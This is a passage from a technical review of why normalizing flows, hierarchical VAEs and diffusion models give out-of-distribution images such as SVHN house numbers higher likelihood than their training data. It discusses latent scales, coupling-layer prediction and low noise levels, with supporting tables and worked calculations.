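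*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes the influence of local features that generalize between datasets as the "common thread" of earlier work. The part of the explanation about scales is more specific to flows.

### What each scale contributes

Because a flow is reversible, it can turn latents back into an image. Schirrmeister and colleagues used their three-scale Glow to turn two images into latents, exchanged some of the latents, and ran the flow backwards. The resulting image showed the object from whichever image had supplied the latents of the final scale. The latents of the first two scales, three quarters of the total, mostly affect the details.

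Experiments on other flows also found that the last latents matter most to the appearance of the whole image, but differed on how much meaning those latents carry. *Jacobian Determinant of Normalizing Flows* (2021) replaced some of the latents of high-resolution portraits with random noise in an eight-level flow, and found that the later levels were more informative for reconstructing the portrait. Dinh and colleagues had earlier kept only the last half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of the latents in Real NVP and drawn the rest at random. They concluded that the latents captured graphic properties more than higher-level concepts, and thought that the heavy use of convolution was probably responsible. Kirichenko and colleagues, who reached conclusions consistent with Schirrmeister's at about the same time, could still make out the edges of an image in its latents. The final scale may therefore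 hold the general layout from which a person recognizes an object, rather than an abstract concept such as "horse".

Schirrmeister and colleagues also compared how much each of the three scales contributes to the log-likelihood and found that most of the variation between images comes from the first two. They then used each scale's contribution alone as a score for distinguishing CIFAR-10, the training distribution, from SVHN.

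| Contribution used as the score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 7.0% |
| Scale 2 | 13.5% |
| Scale 3 (final) | 92.9% |

A random house number scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image 93% of the time at scale 1, but only 7% of the time at the final scale. So the trained flow does contain the information needed to tell the two datasets apart, but it is lost when the three scales' contributions are added together. For example, if a house number scored 2,500 bits higher than a photograph at scale 1, 1,200 bits higher at scale 2, and 400 bits lower at the final scale, its total would still be 3,300 bits higher, which is the average gap in the first reports of the paradox.

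This is the best evidence for the role of scales. It goes beyond the correlations because a general tendency to give simple images high scores would not by itself predict that the order reverses at the final scale. However, the results are weaker for CIFAR-100 and for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and towers. CIFAR-100 is an especially hard test because it differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in which animals and objects appear. The final scale's success with SVHN may partly come from the distinctive layout of house numbers, with a few large digits on a plain background.

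The early scales dominate partly because they hold three times as many latents as the final one. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) makes the same point about hierarchical VAEs, which describe an image with several layers of latents. The lowest layers are closest to the pixels and usually have the most latents. A layer's term in the ELBO tends to grow with its number of latents, so the top layers, where information about the image's subject tends to be, have very little influence on the total.

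They looked for shared low-level features by training one such VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then giving both the same images. The two networks' features were strongly correlated in early layers and less so in later ones. The network trained on clothing could also reconstruct handwritten digits surprisingly well.

Havtorn and colleagues then drew the latents of the lowest layers from the model's prediction based on the layers above, rather than inferring them from the image. They measured how well the model still accounted for the image. The table gives the average bits per dimension for a four-layer VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

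| Layers inferred from the image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.74 | 2.62 |
| All but the lowest | 17.8 | 10.2 |
| The top two | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| The top layer only | 75.7 | 93.9 |

When the two lowest layers are left out, in-distribution images score higher on average than out-of-distribution ones, much as they do at Glow's final scale. Leaving out the two lowest layers of a ten-layer VAE with an existing design also reversed the order. The resemblance to Glow is limited because individual scores still overlap. In the test of FashionMNIST against MNIST, the best score of this kind did only slightly better than chance.

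Havtorn and colleagues also suggest why the paradox occurs in only one direction. A model trained on complex images learns a diverse set of low-level features that can also describe simpler images, while a model trained on simple images learns a smaller set that is inadequate for complex ones. This explanation complements the toy model above, in which both models have the same form and the asymmetry arises only because smooth images have smaller differences.

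### Latents close to zero

Each scale contributes both a latent-density term and a volume term to the likelihood, and the explanation so far leaves open whether local detail raises one or both. Kamkari and colleagues set out a more specific version in 2024, which attributes the excess likelihood to the latents. Sharp edges and other high-frequency features are common to all natural image datasets. According to this version, training on these features causes the shallow latents of natural images to cluster tightly around zero. The standard Gaussian is densest there, so these latents raise the likelihood of a natural image whether or not it resembles the training data.

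Latents with mean 0 and standard deviation σ have an average log-density of −0.92 − σ²/2 nats each under the standard Gaussian. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 therefore adds 0.375 nats per latent, or about 1,250 bits across the 2,304 latents of the first two scales in the example Glow. If all of these latents were exactly zero, the gain over σ = 1 would be about 1,660 bits, or 0.54 bits per dimension.

That advantage is large, but it accounts for only half of the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the first reports. If the shallow latents of CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 1, most of the rest would have to come from the volume term.

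This version is appealing because it might explain why flows give such low likelihoods to their own samples. Running a flow forwards on an image it generated recovers the latents drawn from the standard Gaussian, which by design have a standard deviation of 1 at every scale. If the shallow latents of natural images have a much smaller spread, this raises their likelihood relative to that of generated images, even when the natural images are of a kind the flow was not trained on.

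Kamkari and colleagues credit the claim about shallow latents to Schirrmeister and colleagues, but it goes further than the 2020 paper. The distribution that centres on zero in that paper is of pixel differences, and Schirrmeister and colleagues did not measure the spread of the latents at any scale. The claim is therefore best regarded as Kamkari and colleagues' interpretation of the 2020 results.

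A flow can rescale its values, so small pixel differences do not have to produce small latents. Suppose a group of latents has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images. Doubling them would lower the average latent-density term by 0.375 per latent but raise the volume term by log 2, or 0.693. The log-likelihood would improve by 0.318 per latent, so training should favour the doubling. The best scale is the one that gives the latents a standard deviation of 1, however smooth the training images are. Osada and colleagues similarly describe training as a balance between drawing latents into the dense region and spreading them out to increase the volume term.

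Images smoother than the training set could still map to latent values closer to zero, because the flow's scale was fitted to rougher images. This weaker claim could help explain why SVHN gets higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. It would not explain why test images from the training distribution also get higher likelihoods than the flow's own samples, since a well-fitted flow should give both the same spread of latent values.

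Kamkari and colleagues' own results also include a counterexample. A flow trained on SVHN nearly always assigned higher likelihood to its own samples than to CIFAR-10 images. If the shallow latents of all natural images clustered near zero and this determined the likelihood, the CIFAR-10 images should have scored higher than the samples.

Direct measurements also give this view little support, though they concern the whole latent vector, not the shallow scales specifically. Osada and colleagues report that in flows trained on CIFAR-10, the vector's length is close to 55.4 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, which is what 3,072 latents with a standard deviation of 1 would give. They had proposed, slightly before Kamkari and colleagues, that simple images are drawn towards the densest part of the latent space. This is a separate hypothesis about image complexity and does not single out the latents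 of the early scales.

Kamkari and colleagues propose the idea only as a possible explanation for flows. They note that it does not conclusively explain why diffusion models behave the same way, and that it does not explain why a model would generate images to which it assigns such low likelihoods.

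## The view that coupling layers reward any image whose pixels are predictable from their neighbours

Neighbouring pixels differ little in smooth images, but this alone does not explain how a flow turns small differences into high density. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to the coupling layers. They argue that training pushes each layer to predict some pixels from others, and that a layer trained on one kind of image can predict the pixels of other kinds just as well.

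### What a layer gains from a good prediction

A coupling layer rescales and shifts some pixels, called the masked pixels, using a log-scale s and a shift t that its network computes from the other, visible ones. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version, the layer replaces a masked pixel x with

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

and adds s to the volume term. Training therefore favours large log-scales. But a large s also magnifies x + t, and a large value among the latents is very unlikely under the Gaussian. The layer can afford a large s only if x + t is close to zero, which means that −t has to be an accurate prediction of the masked pixel.

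If y goes straight into the latents, the pixel's contribution to the log-likelihood is

s − 0.92 − ½ (x + t)² · exp(2s)

This is the log-density of x under a Gaussian with mean −t and standard deviation exp(−s). In effect, the network predicts the pixel with a margin of error, and the log-density is highest on average when that margin matches the typical size of the network's errors.

For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. In a flat patch, the visible neighbours are all close to 0.40, so the network predicts 0.40 with a margin of 0.01. In a busy patch, the neighbours range from 0.2 to 0.8, so it predicts 0.50 with a margin of 0.20. The last row shows what would happen if the network used the flat patch's scale in the busy patch.

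| Masked pixel | Prediction (−t) | True value | Log-scale s | Latent | Latent-density term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 0.40 | 0.41 | 4.61 | 1.0 | −1.42 | 3.19 |
| Busy patch | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 1.0 | −1.42 | 0.19 |
| Busy patch, scale too large | 0.50 | 0.70 | 4.61 | 20.0 | −200.92 | −196.31 |

The flat pixel scores 3.00 nats (4.3 bits) higher than the busy one. Both have the same latent, so the whole difference comes from the volume term. The calculation does not depend on what the picture shows.

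Halving the typical error adds one bit per pixel value. If all the latents worked this way, predicting house numbers about twice as accurately as animals and vehicles would be enough to produce the flow's gap of 1.07 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Copying the neighbours

In a checkerboard mask, every masked pixel has visible pixels directly above, below and beside it. Channel masks also leave close neighbours visible, because the squeeze puts the four pixels of each 2 by 2 block in different channels and the mask hides only half of the channels. Dinh and colleagues chose both patterns to "exploit the local correlation structure of images", so the reliance on neighbours is partly deliberate.

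Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the shifts and log-scales of a small RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST. Although trained only on clothing, its networks also predicted the masked pixels of MNIST digits well. The log-scales were especially large in the background and in large patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. The first layers of a larger RealNVP, trained on 64×64 ImageNet images, also predicted CelebA's celebrity portraits closely. That flow gave higher likelihoods to both CelebA and SVHN than to ImageNet.

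These plots show individual images and do not measure how much of the likelihood comes from predictability. Schirrmeister and colleagues ran a more quantitative test, combining the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes determine how closely pixels a given distance apart resemble each other on average, while the phases largely determine which shapes appear. The mixtures were much closer in content to the images that supplied the phases. But their Glow likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases. This is the expected result if the likelihood mostly reflects how well pixels predict their neighbours.

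Predictability could also explain why slight noise removes SVHN's advantage. In a very smooth patch, where the network uses a scale of 250, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes an error of 2.5 in the latent and lowers the log-likelihood by about 3.1 nats per pixel on average. The network could limit this loss by lowering its scale when the visible pixels are noisy too, but it would then lose some of the volume term. Kim and Yoon, who ran the noise experiment, attribute the effect to entropy, a measure of how varied a collection of images is. They prove that a lower bound on the average advantage of in-distribution images rises with the amount of noise added to the OOD images. Independent pixel noise both raises entropy and reduces predictability, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

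Newer flows have kept the coupling layer but changed the network inside it. *Jet* (2024) cuts the image into patches, splits their values into two halves, and uses a Vision Transformer, which can combine information from all the patches, to compute the scales and shifts for one half from the other. *JetFormer* (2024) builds on this design but splits the values only by channel, because splitting by position brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. Its networks still receive half of the values at every position, so they can in principle use the same local correlations.

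### Passing information between layers

Kirichenko and colleagues found that layers can also predict pixels that have no visible neighbours. They trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST with horizontal masks, which hide one half of the image at a time. The first layer changes the bottom half using the top, the second changes the top using the bottom, and the third changes the bottom again. They then ran this flow on MNIST digits.

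The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and seemed to change it very little. But the second layer predicted the top half of the digit almost perfectly, and the third did the same for the bottom. A network trained only on clothing could not predict the top of a digit from its bottom half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in small changes to the bottom half, and the second layer recovered it from those changes. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

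A simplified case shows when this exchange raises the likelihood. Let the top half be one number, a, and the bottom half another, b, both typically about 1 in size. The first layer replaces b with b + 100a. The second layer estimates a by dividing the result by 100. The error is only b/100, so the layer can use a scale of 100. But the bottom half is now about 100 times too large for the Gaussian, and the third layer has to shrink it by a factor of 100, which cancels the gain.

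Now suppose the top half is fifty pixels of nearly the same colour. The same encoded number predicts all fifty, so the second layer gains about log 100 on each pixel, while the third layer loses about log 100 only once. Co-adaptation should therefore favour images in which a few numbers describe many pixels. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' remark that large patches of a single colour make the information easy to encode and decode.

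The horizontal masks were chosen to make the effect visible. Co-adaptation may also operate with the usual checkerboard and channel masks, alongside the copying of neighbours, but this is a hypothesis.

### Edges in the latents

A flow's latents can retain visible edges from the input image, which one might not expect if the flow recognized objects and scored images accordingly. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the squeezes to display the latents as an image. For a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the latents of both clothing and digits looked noisy, but the edges of a digit were recognizable. When they averaged the latents over 40 draws of dequantization noise, the edges of the original image stood out clearly. A RealNVP trained on CelebA gave similar results for house numbers, and some edges were also visible for the portraits.

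The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images was sharpest when the trained flow's batch normalization used statistics from the current batch of images. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. During training, it takes these statistics from the current batch, but afterwards it normally uses averages accumulated over the training set. With current-batch statistics, the latents of a FashionMNIST image showed no visible structure, while those of a handwritten 7 clearly kept the digit's shape.

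Song, Song and Ermon had already found in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) that this switch greatly changes the likelihood. The table gives their RealNVP results in bits per dimension.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accumulated statistics | Current-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
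| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

With current-batch statistics, the flow assigns OOD images a far lower likelihood than in-distribution images. The clearest picture of a digit in the latents therefore comes from a setting in which the flow does not assign digits too high a likelihood. That picture helps explain why switching to current-batch statistics lowers the likelihood of OOD images, but it is not direct evidence about why that likelihood is normally so high.

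In the public NeurIPS reviews of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that visible edges do not prove that the latents contain only visual appearance. Information about the object could be spread thinly across all the latents, where nobody would notice it in a plot and averaging over noise might not reveal it. The reviewer also objected to drawing conclusions from the first few layers, because early layers of image classifiers detect edges too, yet the whole network can recognize objects.

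The same reviewer suggested measuring how strongly each latent depends on each pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for a FashionMNIST image and found that most latents depended only on nearby pixels, although more distant pixels weakly affected latents at the edges of the object. The layers' average contributions to the volume term were fairly even, with more variation in the first few. This counts against the reviewer's suggestion that the first layers might dominate that term, though variation between images matters more for detection than the average.

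Another of their experiments shows that flows do learn something about objects. In a RealNVP trained on CelebA, they replaced the latents for a 10 by 10 square at the centre of an image with random draws and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings barely changed, as expected if each latent corresponds to a place in the image. But a face appeared in the square, even when the original image was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph.

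The reviewer suggested instead that the flow may model objects correctly even though the likelihood barely reflects this. The reviewer roughly estimated that an image's content accounts for perhaps 20 bits and its pixel values for 20,000, so a variation of one part in a thousand in the local statistics would be enough to obscure the content. The published paper acknowledges that flows often generate images similar in content to their training data, but leaves open how they do it. The reviewer's weaker conclusion is better supported than the claim that flows fail to learn content, and it also explains why a model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers.

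### Agreement and disagreement with the account based on scales

In both accounts, local detail common to most images dominates the likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues plotted the difference between a pixel and the mean of its neighbours, which is a simple version of x + t, the error left after a coupling layer's prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues also explain why small errors raise the density.

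The paradox does not depend on splitting off latents at several scales. A RealNVP with eight coupling layers, checkerboard masks and no squeezes still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA, and MNIST higher ones than FashionMNIST. But predictability alone does not explain why the final scale of Glow ranks CIFAR-10 above SVHN. A possible reason is that each position at that scale summarizes a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and neighbouring patches have less in common than neighbouring pixels, so copying from neighbours helps less.

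Co-adaptation is a more substantial difference because it can carry information from one half of an image to the other, so a flow could assign high likelihood to simple images without relying on local detail. Different masks and narrower networks, which hinder both copying and co-adaptation, reduce the likelihood advantage of OOD images but do not always remove it.

Masks cannot be the general cause of the paradox, since it also occurs in models without coupling layers. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a continuous flow that generates speech, and attributes it to a similar preference for low-level structure. Kirichenko and colleagues expected many of their conclusions to extend to other flows, but studied only coupling layers. The reward for accurate prediction is not unique to these layers, since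 PixelCNN's likelihood also depends directly on how well it predicts each pixel.

Coupling layers should have less to copy when the data are less correlated. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* extends this argument to tables, whose columns are usually less correlated than neighbouring pixels. A flow's likelihood ranked anomalies above normal data more often than not in only one of 47 tabular datasets, where the AUROC was 0.465. However, tables also have far fewer dimensions than images, and the main experiments used a flow whose volume term is constant, so the results do not isolate the effect of correlation.

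Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by the copying of neighbours. It used independent component analysis to convert images into 1,024 numbers that depend on one another as little as possible, and trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on them. This left no neighbouring pixels to copy, yet the AUROC was 0.231 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.121 for CelebA against SVHN. A flow might still use a looser kind of predictability, through s instead of t. If the components of a smooth image tend to be small together, the network can predict from small visible components that the hidden ones are probably small too, and safely raise their scale without knowing their values.

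## The view that diffusion models inherit the problem from low noise levels

Diffusion models rank SVHN above CIFAR-10 as decisively as flows do, even though they have no coupling layers and do not split off latents at several scales. If fine detail dominates their likelihood too, the mechanism must be different. The usual proposal is that noise levels play the role that scales play in flows. Removing a little noise mainly involves fine detail, while removing a lot means reconstructing the whole picture, and the likelihood adds up the errors at every level. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell argue that simple images gain their advantage at the lowest noise levels, where the noise in them is easiest to predict.

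### How the likelihood weights each noise level

Each small step towards a cleaner image lowers the ELBO by half the rise in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) times the squared error of the denoised image. The SNR is enormous when there is little noise, so tiny errors at low noise levels can reduce the ELBO as much as large errors at higher ones.

To see how much they cost, divide the noisy image by α_t. It becomes x + √v · ε, where v = 1/SNR is the variance of the noise relative to the image. A small change in the SNR equals the SNR times the change in its logarithm, so a short stretch of the process costs

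½ · (‖x − x̂‖² / v) · Δlog v

where Δlog v is the size of the change in log v. The ratio in brackets compares the remaining error with the noise. If the network removed no noise at all, the error would average v per pixel value, and the ratio would equal the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If it removed all the noise, the ratio would be zero. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, call this ratio the effective dimensionality around the image, provided the denoiser is the best possible one. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which the denoiser cannot tell noise from genuine variation.

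Doubling the standard deviation of the noise multiplies v by four, and ½ log 4 = log 2, so each effective dimension requires one bit for every doubling. The doubling from 1 to 2 brightness levels, which is barely visible, counts as much as the doubling from 64 to 128, which nearly destroys the picture.

For example, suppose that over one doubling a network removes 90% of the squared noise from a flat image but only 40% from a textured one. That doubling adds 307 bits to the flat image's code length and 1,843 bits to the textured image's, a difference of 0.5 bits per dimension.

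### What a little noise hides

Gaussian noise has the same variance at every spatial frequency, whereas the variance of photographs falls steeply from low frequencies to high ones. A little noise therefore hides only the fine detail and leaves the shapes visible.

A simplified denoiser shows how this affects the likelihood. Treat each Fourier component of an image separately, and let S be its variance in the training images. The best linear estimate multiplies the noisy component by S/(S + v). If the squared size of the component in a test image is P, its contribution to the effective dimensionality is

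(S² + vP) / (S + v)²

Summing the loss over all noise levels gives ½(log S + P/S) plus a constant, which is the negative log-density of a Gaussian with variance S, as expected. A component that is weaker than in the training images (P smaller than S) therefore raises the likelihood, regardless of what the image shows.

The formula also shows which noise levels produce the gain. The part that depends on P is largest when v = S, and half of it falls between v = S/3 and v = 3S. If a fine component typically has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels, an image without it gets half of its gain from noise with a standard deviation between about 1.2 and 3.5 levels. For a coarse component with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the range is about 12 to 35.

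There are also more fine components than coarse ones. In one colour channel of a 32 by 32 image, three quarters of the components lie above half the maximum frequency horizontally, vertically or both. Every component counts equally in the sum of the P/S terms, so fine detail can dominate the differences between images even though the model has no separate scales.

But the linear denoiser can produce only part of the effect. An image that lacked all the fine components would gain half a nat on each, or about 0.54 bits per dimension, which is half the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in Glow. A trained network can produce a larger gain because it can detect a flat region through the noise and predict less variation there, much as a coupling layer narrows its margin of error when the visible pixels agree. If it estimated the variation correctly, each halving of a component's standard deviation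 would gain a full bit.

In 2020, Ho and colleagues found that more than half of their CIFAR-10 model's code length described detail that nobody could see. The model needed 3.75 bits per dimension, of which 1.78 described the image down to its least noisy version and 1.97 recovered the exact pixel values from that version. The typical error before this last step was only 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 255. This helped explain how a model could generate excellent pictures and still have a mediocre likelihood. It is weaker evidence about why out-of-distribution images get high likelihood, because bits that all images need equally do not affect their ranking.

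### Where the reversal appears

To find the noise levels at which unfamiliar images gain likelihood over familiar ones, Goodier and Campbell trained diffusion models with 1,000 noise levels and plotted the average error in the predicted noise at each level. The table shows which dataset had the lower error, which raises its likelihood.

| Trained on | OOD images | Lower error at low noise | Lower error at higher noise |
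|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | MNIST | MNIST |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | SVHN |

The FashionMNIST model behaves as the low-noise view predicts. At low noise levels, it denoises digits on a plain black background more easily than clothing. With more noise, it has to fill in the shape from what it learned in training, which it does better for clothing.

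The CIFAR-10 model fits this view less well. Its error is lower on SVHN house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images at every noise level, including levels that hide far more than texture. If SVHN's only advantage were its lack of fine detail, the error curves should cross, as they do for FashionMNIST.

The linear denoiser suggests an explanation. Images that vary less than the training set at both coarse and fine frequencies would also have an advantage at high noise levels. SVHN images may fit this description, since many show a few large digits on a plain background, whereas MNIST's white strokes contrast strongly with black. If so, SVHN's advantage comes from low variation at all scales, not only in fine detail.

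Glow's final scale, by contrast, ranked CIFAR-10 above SVHN, so high noise levels in a diffusion model evidently do not isolate the same information as the last latents of a flow.

A weaker form of the low-noise view is probably true for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, namely that the excess loss of CIFAR-10 images is largest at low noise. Goodier and Campbell also built a detection score by subtracting the average loss over all noise levels from the average over the lowest ones. It separated FashionMNIST from MNIST perfectly when they used the lowest third of the levels, and CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of up to 0.964. Kamkari and colleagues got 0.829 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN when they adapted the score to their own diffusion model. If the excess loss were the same at every level, the subtraction would cancel it, and the score could hardly separate the two datasets.

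### Two contradictory results for the full loss

Goodier and Campbell also used the loss over all noise levels as a detection score, and it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN very well. This result contradicts the likelihoods that Kamkari and colleagues reported.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss, Goodier and Campbell | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| Likelihood, Kamkari and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.240 |

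The full loss is not a true ELBO. It uses the absolute error in the predicted noise instead of the squared error, and it multiplies the error at time t by 0.5 + t/T, where T is the last time step. Goodier and Campbell chose this weight to reduce the influence of low noise levels.

The change is larger than it looks. The likelihood weights the squared error in the predicted noise by how fast the logarithm of the SNR falls. With the cosine noise schedule they used, this logarithm falls more than 20 times as fast 1% of the way through the process as halfway through. Their weight instead gives the early point about half the influence of the midpoint.

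This could explain the FashionMNIST result. The curves for clothing and digits cross, so which scores better overall depends on how the noise levels are weighted, and extra weight on high noise favours clothing.

It cannot easily explain the CIFAR-10 result. If SVHN has a lower average error at every noise level, it has a lower average total under any set of positive weights, so the model should mostly assign SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. An AUROC of 0.941 in the other direction would be possible only if a minority of CIFAR-10 images had errors large enough to raise the average on their own. The use of absolute error does not explain the result either, because Goodier and Campbell used it throughout.

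Kamkari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the models were formulated, since they used the probability-flow likelihood rather than the variational bound. But the two quantities usually rank images alike. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found a strong correlation between them on 512 images generated by each of two CIFAR-10 models. They did not test the house numbers in SVHN, but a complete reversal there would still be surprising. Kamkari and colleagues also tried a noising process that adds increasing noise without scaling down the image's pixel values, and got similarly low AUROCs of 0.088 for SVHN and 0.211 for MNIST.

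A simpler possibility is that the published AUROCs for the full loss were computed with the wrong sign. If the calculation treated a higher loss as a sign of a familiar image, the corrected values would be 0.059 and 0.216, close to 0.064 and 0.240. This would also agree with the loss curves for CIFAR-10. It is only a conjecture from the numbers, but until someone checks it against the original code, 0.941 is poor evidence that diffusion models avoid the paradox.

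### Cartoons and blurred photographs

Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest likelihood, rather than scoring existing images.

Their high-density sampler begins like ordinary generation, removing noise step by step until it reaches a chosen noise level. From there it follows the equation

dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇ log p_s(y)

back to a clean image. This is the usual random generation process with the randomness left out. The probability-flow equation has only half as strong a pull towards high density. If the data were Gaussian, the path would end almost exactly at the most likely clean image given the noisy one. For real images it is an approximation, but it works well. At each noise level they tried on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary completions of the same noisy image was more likely than the sampler's.

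The next table gives average negative log-likelihoods in bits per dimension. The range for the sampler covers different starting levels. FFHQ-256 contains portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. Values can be negative because a density has no upper limit.

| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for likelihood | 4.44 | 0.24 to 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for image quality | 4.23 | 0.46 to 2.74 |
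| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 to −2.10 |
| FFHQ-256 | 1.01 | −4.01 to −2.58 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 to −0.66 |

These images are blank when the deterministic part of sampling begins at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings when it begins at a moderate level, and blurry pictures when it begins at a low level. None of the training sets contains cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which applies diffusion to a compressed version of the image, gave similar results even when each prompt began with "A photo of".

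The pattern fits the link between noise level and scale of detail. When only a little noise remains, the layout is fixed and the sampler produces the most likely fine detail, which is almost none. If it starts at a higher noise level, it can also simplify surfaces and shapes, and at the highest levels it can remove the subject.

Frequency alone does not easily explain why cartoons score far above ordinary samples, since their crisp outlines contain plenty of high frequencies. But cartoons lack texture. The network can accurately restore a clean outline because it is easy to recognize through slight noise, while the exact pattern of hair or grass is unpredictable. The likelihood apparently depends on the amount of unpredictable detail, which frequency indicates only roughly.

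Comparing the two CIFAR-10 models helps separate the effects of training from those of scoring. The model trained for image quality used a loss with less weight on low noise levels, yet its high-density samples gained almost as much as the other model's. So putting less weight on low noise during training does not remove the preference for simple images. The likelihood formula still gives those levels full weight when it scores an image.

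To test the effect of blur directly, Karczewski and colleagues then blurred each of 192 test portraits from FFHQ-256 by six different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Each blurred portrait has the same subject as its original, so a difference in subject can't explain the increase.

They also compared the likelihoods with the size of each image as a compressed PNG file, a common measure of how much information an image contains. The correlation was 97%, with smaller files having higher likelihoods. But 1,152 of the 1,344 images were artificially blurred, and blur strongly affects both quantities, so the correlation among unaltered portraits could be considerably lower.

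Their explanation is that simple images have few local factors of variation. A diffusion model estimates densities at many noise levels, and how the density changes as noise is added depends on the number of these factors. This number is close to the effective dimensionality in the formula above.

### Densities measured across noise levels

Guth and colleagues measured this quantity for real photographs. They trained a network to output the log-density of a noisy image, using two objectives. The first is the usual denoising task. The second trains the output to change correctly with the noise variance, which keeps the log-densities consistent across noise levels and makes the total probability come to one. The trained network then computes a likelihood in a single pass, without an integral over noise levels.

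They scored 50,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The most likely images showed small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, and the least likely were filled with dense texture. The highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest, a difference of 11.4 bits per pixel. Raising a photograph's contrast lowered its likelihood, while changing its brightness had little effect. All of these photographs came from the same source as the training data, so simple images can receive higher likelihoods even without a change of dataset.

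The ranking also changes little with the training set. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs, the networks gave nearly identical values to each image. Chance features of the training sample therefore cannot explain why some photographs score so high, but a bias shared by both networks still could.

Their measurements show more precisely which noise levels matter. Images with high likelihood had low effective dimensionality. Across noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², with brightness running from 0 to 1, some images had almost no effective dimensions while others had nearly all 4,096. The highest variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels out of 255, which anyone would see. The standard deviation doubles nearly five times between 1 and 25 levels, so that part of the range alone would create a log-likelihood difference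 of almost five bits per pixel value between two images that stayed at opposite extremes throughout it.

The relevant noise levels are therefore "low" only in a loose sense, because texture that remains visible under moderate noise matters as well as invisible detail. Guth and colleagues add that rounding pixel values makes their estimates less meaningful at variances below about 10⁻⁵, where the noise is smaller than one brightness level.

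In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) trained a density model on ImageNet at the same resolution and reached 2.94 bits per dimension, against 3.36 for Guth and colleagues. They report that it gives higher likelihood to sharper images than to blurrier ones, which seems at first to contradict the earlier results on blur.

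Their evidence is a visual comparison of the most and least likely test images. The most likely had sharper contours, and the least likely contained regular geometric patterns. But photographs differ in many ways besides sharpness. For example, a crisp object on an empty background can have less texture than a soft picture full of pattern. The blurred portraits are a better test because only the blur changes, but Karczewski and colleagues ran that test on faces and with a different model, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the newer one.

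Unfamiliar images without any predictable structure do not receive high likelihoods. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) applied a density model of greyscale ImageNet photographs to several kinds of synthetic image and reported low likelihoods for the noise-like ones. Glow also assigns low likelihoods to random pixels.

All these studies use noise that affects every frequency equally, so the noise level is an indirect measure of frequency. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method of Guth and colleagues to noise that is stronger in some directions than others. With such a model, researchers could in principle add noise to fine detail alone and measure how much of the likelihood depends on that detail.

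### What the view leaves unexplained

Kamkari and colleagues regard the preference for high-frequency features at low noise as a possible but inconclusive explanation for the high likelihood of OOD images.

One difficulty for this view is that the FashionMNIST diffusion model scores MNIST too high but not Omniglot, which also shows simple strokes on plain backgrounds. The crossing loss curves are consistent with this result, since Omniglot could lose more at high noise than it gains at low noise. But nobody has plotted the curves for Omniglot, and the view does not predict which effect will be larger.

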